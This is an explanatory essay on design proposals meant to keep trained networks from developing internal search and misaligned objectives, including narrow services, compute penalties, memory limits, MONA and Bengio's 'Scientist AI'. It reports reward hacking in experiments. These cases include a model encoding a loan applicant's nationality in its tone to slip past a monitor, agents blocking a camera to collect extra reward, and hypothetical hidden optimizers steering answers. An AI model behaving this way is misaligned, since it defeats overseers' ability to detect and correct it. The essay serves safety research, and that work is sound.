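Only a species that can reason would ask how planning evolved, and this selection effect makes its own existence weak evidence of how often evolution produces planners. Corvids are better evidence, because their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. Mugan and MacIver also name jumping spiders and cephalopods as the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning, and both have unusually sharp vision. Habits seem to be much older than planning. Lampreys and mammals share the basic layout of the brain circuit that supports habits, which suggests that the habit system evolved very early in the history of vertebrates and that planning evolved later, in some of their descendants.

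## Design choices meant to discourage learned optimizers

Developers could try to remove the conditions that favor learned search, since they choose a network's tasks, training horizon and memory. They could also write the search algorithm themselves, or train a predictor that isn't rewarded for any particular outcome.

### Narrow tasks and separate services

Hubinger and colleagues, citing Eric Drexler's 2019 work on AI services, suggested replacing one general system with many separate ones that together have the same abilities. Each would handle less varied tasks, so a general search procedure would help it less.

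In the toy model, replacing one general network with many narrow services reduces reliance on search, but it requires much more training or gives much worse performance. Suppose again that $x$ bits of search take $x^2$ bits of training to build, and that one network with 10,000 bits of training handles 1,000 unrelated instances. It does best by relying entirely on search, which gives it 100 bits of optimization per instance. Now suppose 100 services handle ten instances each. If every service gets its own 10,000 bits of training, it reaches 1,002.5 bits per instance, with only 5 from search, but the total amount of training is 100 times larger. If the services split the original 10,000 bits equally, each reaches only 12.5 bits per instance, including the 5 from search.

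A system trained on a narrow subject can still face a wide range of situations. The Sokoban agent played only one game, but it learned to build and compare routes because its 900,000 levels differed so much. To discourage search, developers would have to limit the variety of situations, not just the subject. This can leave a model unable to handle new tasks. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on few tasks, for example, failed on new ones.

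Hubinger and colleagues also expected fewer mesa-optimizers on tasks that don't benefit from modeling people. Avoiding every task that does benefit from it would rule out training on most text.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, discuss narrow agents for a different reason, to limit the harm an agent could do. Developers could train an agent on a small dataset, or distill it from a general model, and let it act only in its own domain. They warn that several narrow agents might still collude. A program that lets services propose and test plans for one another would also perform a search, even if no single service did.

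### Penalties on run-time computation

A penalty on run time should encourage training to work out heuristics in advance. An ordinary transformer runs all its layers on every input, so developers would have to give it fewer layers or charge it for written reasoning. For example, they could subtract a cost $c$ for each of the $n$ tokens it writes:

$$R' = R - cn.$$

Suppose 10,000 tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 90%, and a correct answer receives a reward of 1. The reasoning then adds 0.5 to the expected reward. With a penalty of $c = 0.00001$ per token, the total penalty is 0.1, so training still favors reasoning. At $c = 0.0001$, the total penalty is 1, so training favors answering immediately, and accuracy falls to 40%. The penalty removes reasoning only when it exceeds the reward that the reasoning adds, so removing useful search also removes the accuracy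 it contributes.

Performance can drop a lot, as He and colleagues found when they erased models' written reasoning. Their experiment measured the effect of reducing computation, but did not test whether networks trained under a penalty contain fewer optimizers. The minimal-circuit counterexamples also suggest that a search might remain even under strict selection for little computation. A penalty on tokens might move some of the search into forward passes, where it is harder to read.

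### Fewer optimizers, but worse objectives

Hubinger and colleagues argued that a time penalty makes mesa-optimizers less likely but also favors mesa-objectives that are quick to evaluate, which are often proxies for the base objective.

If a maze agent needs 50 operations to check whether a cell is an exit and one to check whether it is green, checking 100 cells takes 5,000 operations for the first objective and 100 for the second. If every exit in training has a green arrow, a time penalty favors the agent that looks for green. Evolution may have favored pain for a similar reason. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which would take much longer than responding to pain.

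In discussion of the 2019 paper, a reader proposed a general rule: whatever pushes training toward heuristics makes a mesa-optimizer less likely, but makes a misaligned objective more likely if one does arise. An author agreed that this was a reasonable takeaway, with exceptions. The overall risk is

$$P(\text{misaligned optimizer}) = P(\text{optimizer}) \times P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{optimizer}).$$

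If a penalty cuts the first factor from 50% to 30% but raises the second from 20% to 50%, the risk rises from 10% to 15%. If it cuts the first factor to 10% and still raises the second to 50%, the risk falls to 5%. Nobody knows the real figures, so it is uncertain whether the penalty would raise or lower the risk.

A preference for short programs may have the opposite effect, producing more optimizers but better objectives. Another reader argued that as training data grows to cover every situation that matters, the shortest program that fits it all should eventually pursue the base objective, while the fastest might be a lookup table that acts arbitrarily on anything left out. The author broadly agreed about the direction of the two effects but doubted that the simplest objective consistent with a finite training set would often be exactly the right one.

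### Limits on memory and recurrence

Without memory, a network has to finish any search before it gives its output. Developers can remove recurrent connections or clear the activations after each task. Bengio and colleagues propose a strict version for their predictor, which would start afresh on every query and give the same answer to the same input. They want to stop it from carrying goals, or knowledge of its situation, from one query to the next. They recognize that a hidden agent might infer its situation from the query, and suggest leaving out references to the AI or asking about a hypothetical world in which its answers have no effect.

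Removing memory hurts performance most on long tasks, because an agent that forgets its failed attempts may repeat them. The benefit is also limited. The Sokoban network without memory solved fewer levels than the recurrent agent but still seemed to form plans. A scaffold that saves a model's notes also restores the memory that the architecture lacks.

### Short training horizons and MONA

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the rewards that follow it. If developers set the discount factor to zero, only the immediate reward counts, so training does not reinforce a move for a reward that comes ten steps later. But a maze agent trained this way would learn almost nothing, since most moves bring no immediate reward.

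Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the missing future rewards with an overseer's judgment. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In state $s_t$, training favors the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but it has to predict the consequences rather than observe them.

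MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps that pay off only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, in their model of the training incentives, a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for instance by misleading the overseer.

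They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that a bad program could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

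In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Changing the nationality greatly reduced this model's accuracy but hardly affected the MONA model's.

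The third setting was a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box delivered adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both. If the intended route takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20, the agent receives 0.94 for the intended route and 1.80 for the hack. Ordinary training finds the hack because the second box's reward reinforces the earlier push toward the camera. Under MONA, the agent receives only the step penalty and the overseer's approval for that push, and it learned to deliver one box. Hacking became more common as the researchers lengthened the training horizon.

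MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with each summary. The model then learned to hide hints about nationality in its summaries again, because the frozen copy responded to them.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined how MONA might work without an ideal overseer. In the original data for a neural network agent, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time, while MONA with ideal approval led to no hacking and the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained on examples. The best run still showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have been too incompetent to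 hack.

These experiments measured reward hacking, not whether the networks searched internally. A network might even need to look ahead to predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve. Leela's chess network received feedback on every position and still learned to use information about later moves, so immediate feedback does not prevent planning. MONA makes training less likely to reinforce long-term schemes that the overseer doesn't understand, but it doesn't stop a model from pursuing goals it acquired some other way.

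MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that returns the expected test answers. And it may prevent good strategies that the overseer cannot recognize. Experts first thought AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was a blunder, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose hacks people can usually still detect and correct.

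### Search that people write themselves

If programmers supply a strong search procedure, a network has less to gain from learning one. Hubinger and colleagues suggested a design in which the network learns only to predict the base objective, and ordinary code searches for actions that score well. People would know where the objective was and could test it on particular plans. Training would also penalize wrong predictions even when they led to good actions, which would remove one source of misaligned objectives. The author who accepted the general trade-off considered built-in search an exception because it might reduce both learned optimization and misalignment.

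A learned objective can still be wrong outside its training data. If the network had learned to predict rewards by detecting green arrows, a powerful search would efficiently find plans that lead to green arrows, even when the reward was elsewhere. The network that scores the plans might also be hard to interpret, although the search code would be easy to read.

Built-in search can also reduce capability, at least in some forms. In the 2019 Sokoban comparison, the designs with built-in planning did worse than a plain convolutional network. Chess programs, however, benefit greatly from tree search. Leela's network normally runs inside a tree search but still looks ahead internally, so building in search does not guarantee that the network will learn only heuristics.

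### Predictors without goals

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part, the world model, would generate causal theories. Another, the inference machine, would estimate the probability of an answer given a question, averaging over the theories. Each theory's weight would follow

$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory}) \times 2^{-L},$$

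where $L$ is the theory's length in bits. Training would use a fixed dataset and would never reward an answer for its effects on the world.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the proposal further. The training data would distinguish "someone wrote that the Earth is flat" from "the Earth is flat", so the predictor could explain why people make claims without adopting their beliefs or goals. Developers could not choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after deployment. Any agency would come from a scaffold, which *AI Safety* (2026) describes as receiving a goal, developing a plan and proposing actions. The predictor would estimate the harm from each action, and the system would withhold actions above a risk threshold.

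The proposal is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper gives requirements for labeling the data but no finished algorithm, and its full design does not start from an existing language model. The 2025 plan notes that researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on small, specialized theories. It argues that a good world model would need less real data, but no one knows whether such a system could match current models.

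The main objection is that a good predictor may learn to optimize anyway, for example by learning to predict people who optimize. This need not give the predictor goals of its own. The danger is that it might search for answers that have particular effects on its users.

The 2025 plan argues that the system's preference for short theories makes hidden agendas unlikely, because ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times less probable. But this penalty applies to the theories that the system generates, and a learned optimizer could be in the weights of the network that evaluates them. The plan also argues that limited computing power would penalize a network for scheming, because scheming would leave less computing power for prediction, but this argument is weaker if the network has spare capacity.

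The 2026 paper answers the objection without assuming that the predictor contains no optimizer. It argues that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly calling dangerous actions safe, and that few possible predictors make them. Its central bound is

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training favors some predictors over others. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a trillion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion.

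The bound is useful only if $C$ is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training directly favors dangerous predictors, since it never rewards predictors for the consequences of their predictions. But if internal search improves prediction, training may favor networks that search, and those might be dangerous more often than other networks with the same loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an optimizer in the weights could give coherent explanations while steering answers that matter for safety, but argue that it would either reveal itself in its explanations or make enough errors to raise its loss. However, errors confined to a few rare questions might raise the loss very little.

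### What fits with current training

Developers describe training that mostly does the opposite of what these proposals recommend. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning covered several subjects and produced steadily longer reasoning. Google's 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also discusses training models that reason in writing. According to Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, developers are training AI systems over longer horizons. Such training favors varied tasks, extended computation and credit for delayed results, all of which the proposals would limit.

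| Proposal | What conflicts with this practice | What remains compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow services | Training one model on many kinds of task | Specialized systems for particular jobs |
| Run-time penalties | Rewarding long reasoning when it helps | Limits on depth within a forward pass |
| Limits on memory | Agents that continue work across sessions | Clearing memory between unrelated tasks |
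| MONA | Rewarding steps for distant outcomes | Short horizons for selected tasks |
| Search written by people | Letting the model learn when to explore and backtrack | Scaffolds that test and select candidates |
| Scientist AI | Training agents to achieve outcomes | A separate predictor that checks their actions |

Limiting depth is the design choice closest to existing practice, since OpenAI says its frontier models are at most twice as deep as GPT-4. A depth limit restricts search inside a forward pass, but the model can still search in its written reasoning, where people have a better chance of seeing it.

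MONA could also work with existing models, as the Gemini experiments show. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using it early where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers do not trust their monitors. They describe an intermediate version that counts rewards for the next few steps and relies on approval after that.

The short-term step in the 2025 plan for the Scientist AI is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to predict the harm from an agent's proposed actions. This would fit current practice much more easily than replacing agents with predictors. But it would lack the full design's main safeguard, which is training from scratch without rewards for outcomes, so the fine-tuned model would keep whatever search or goals it had already learned.
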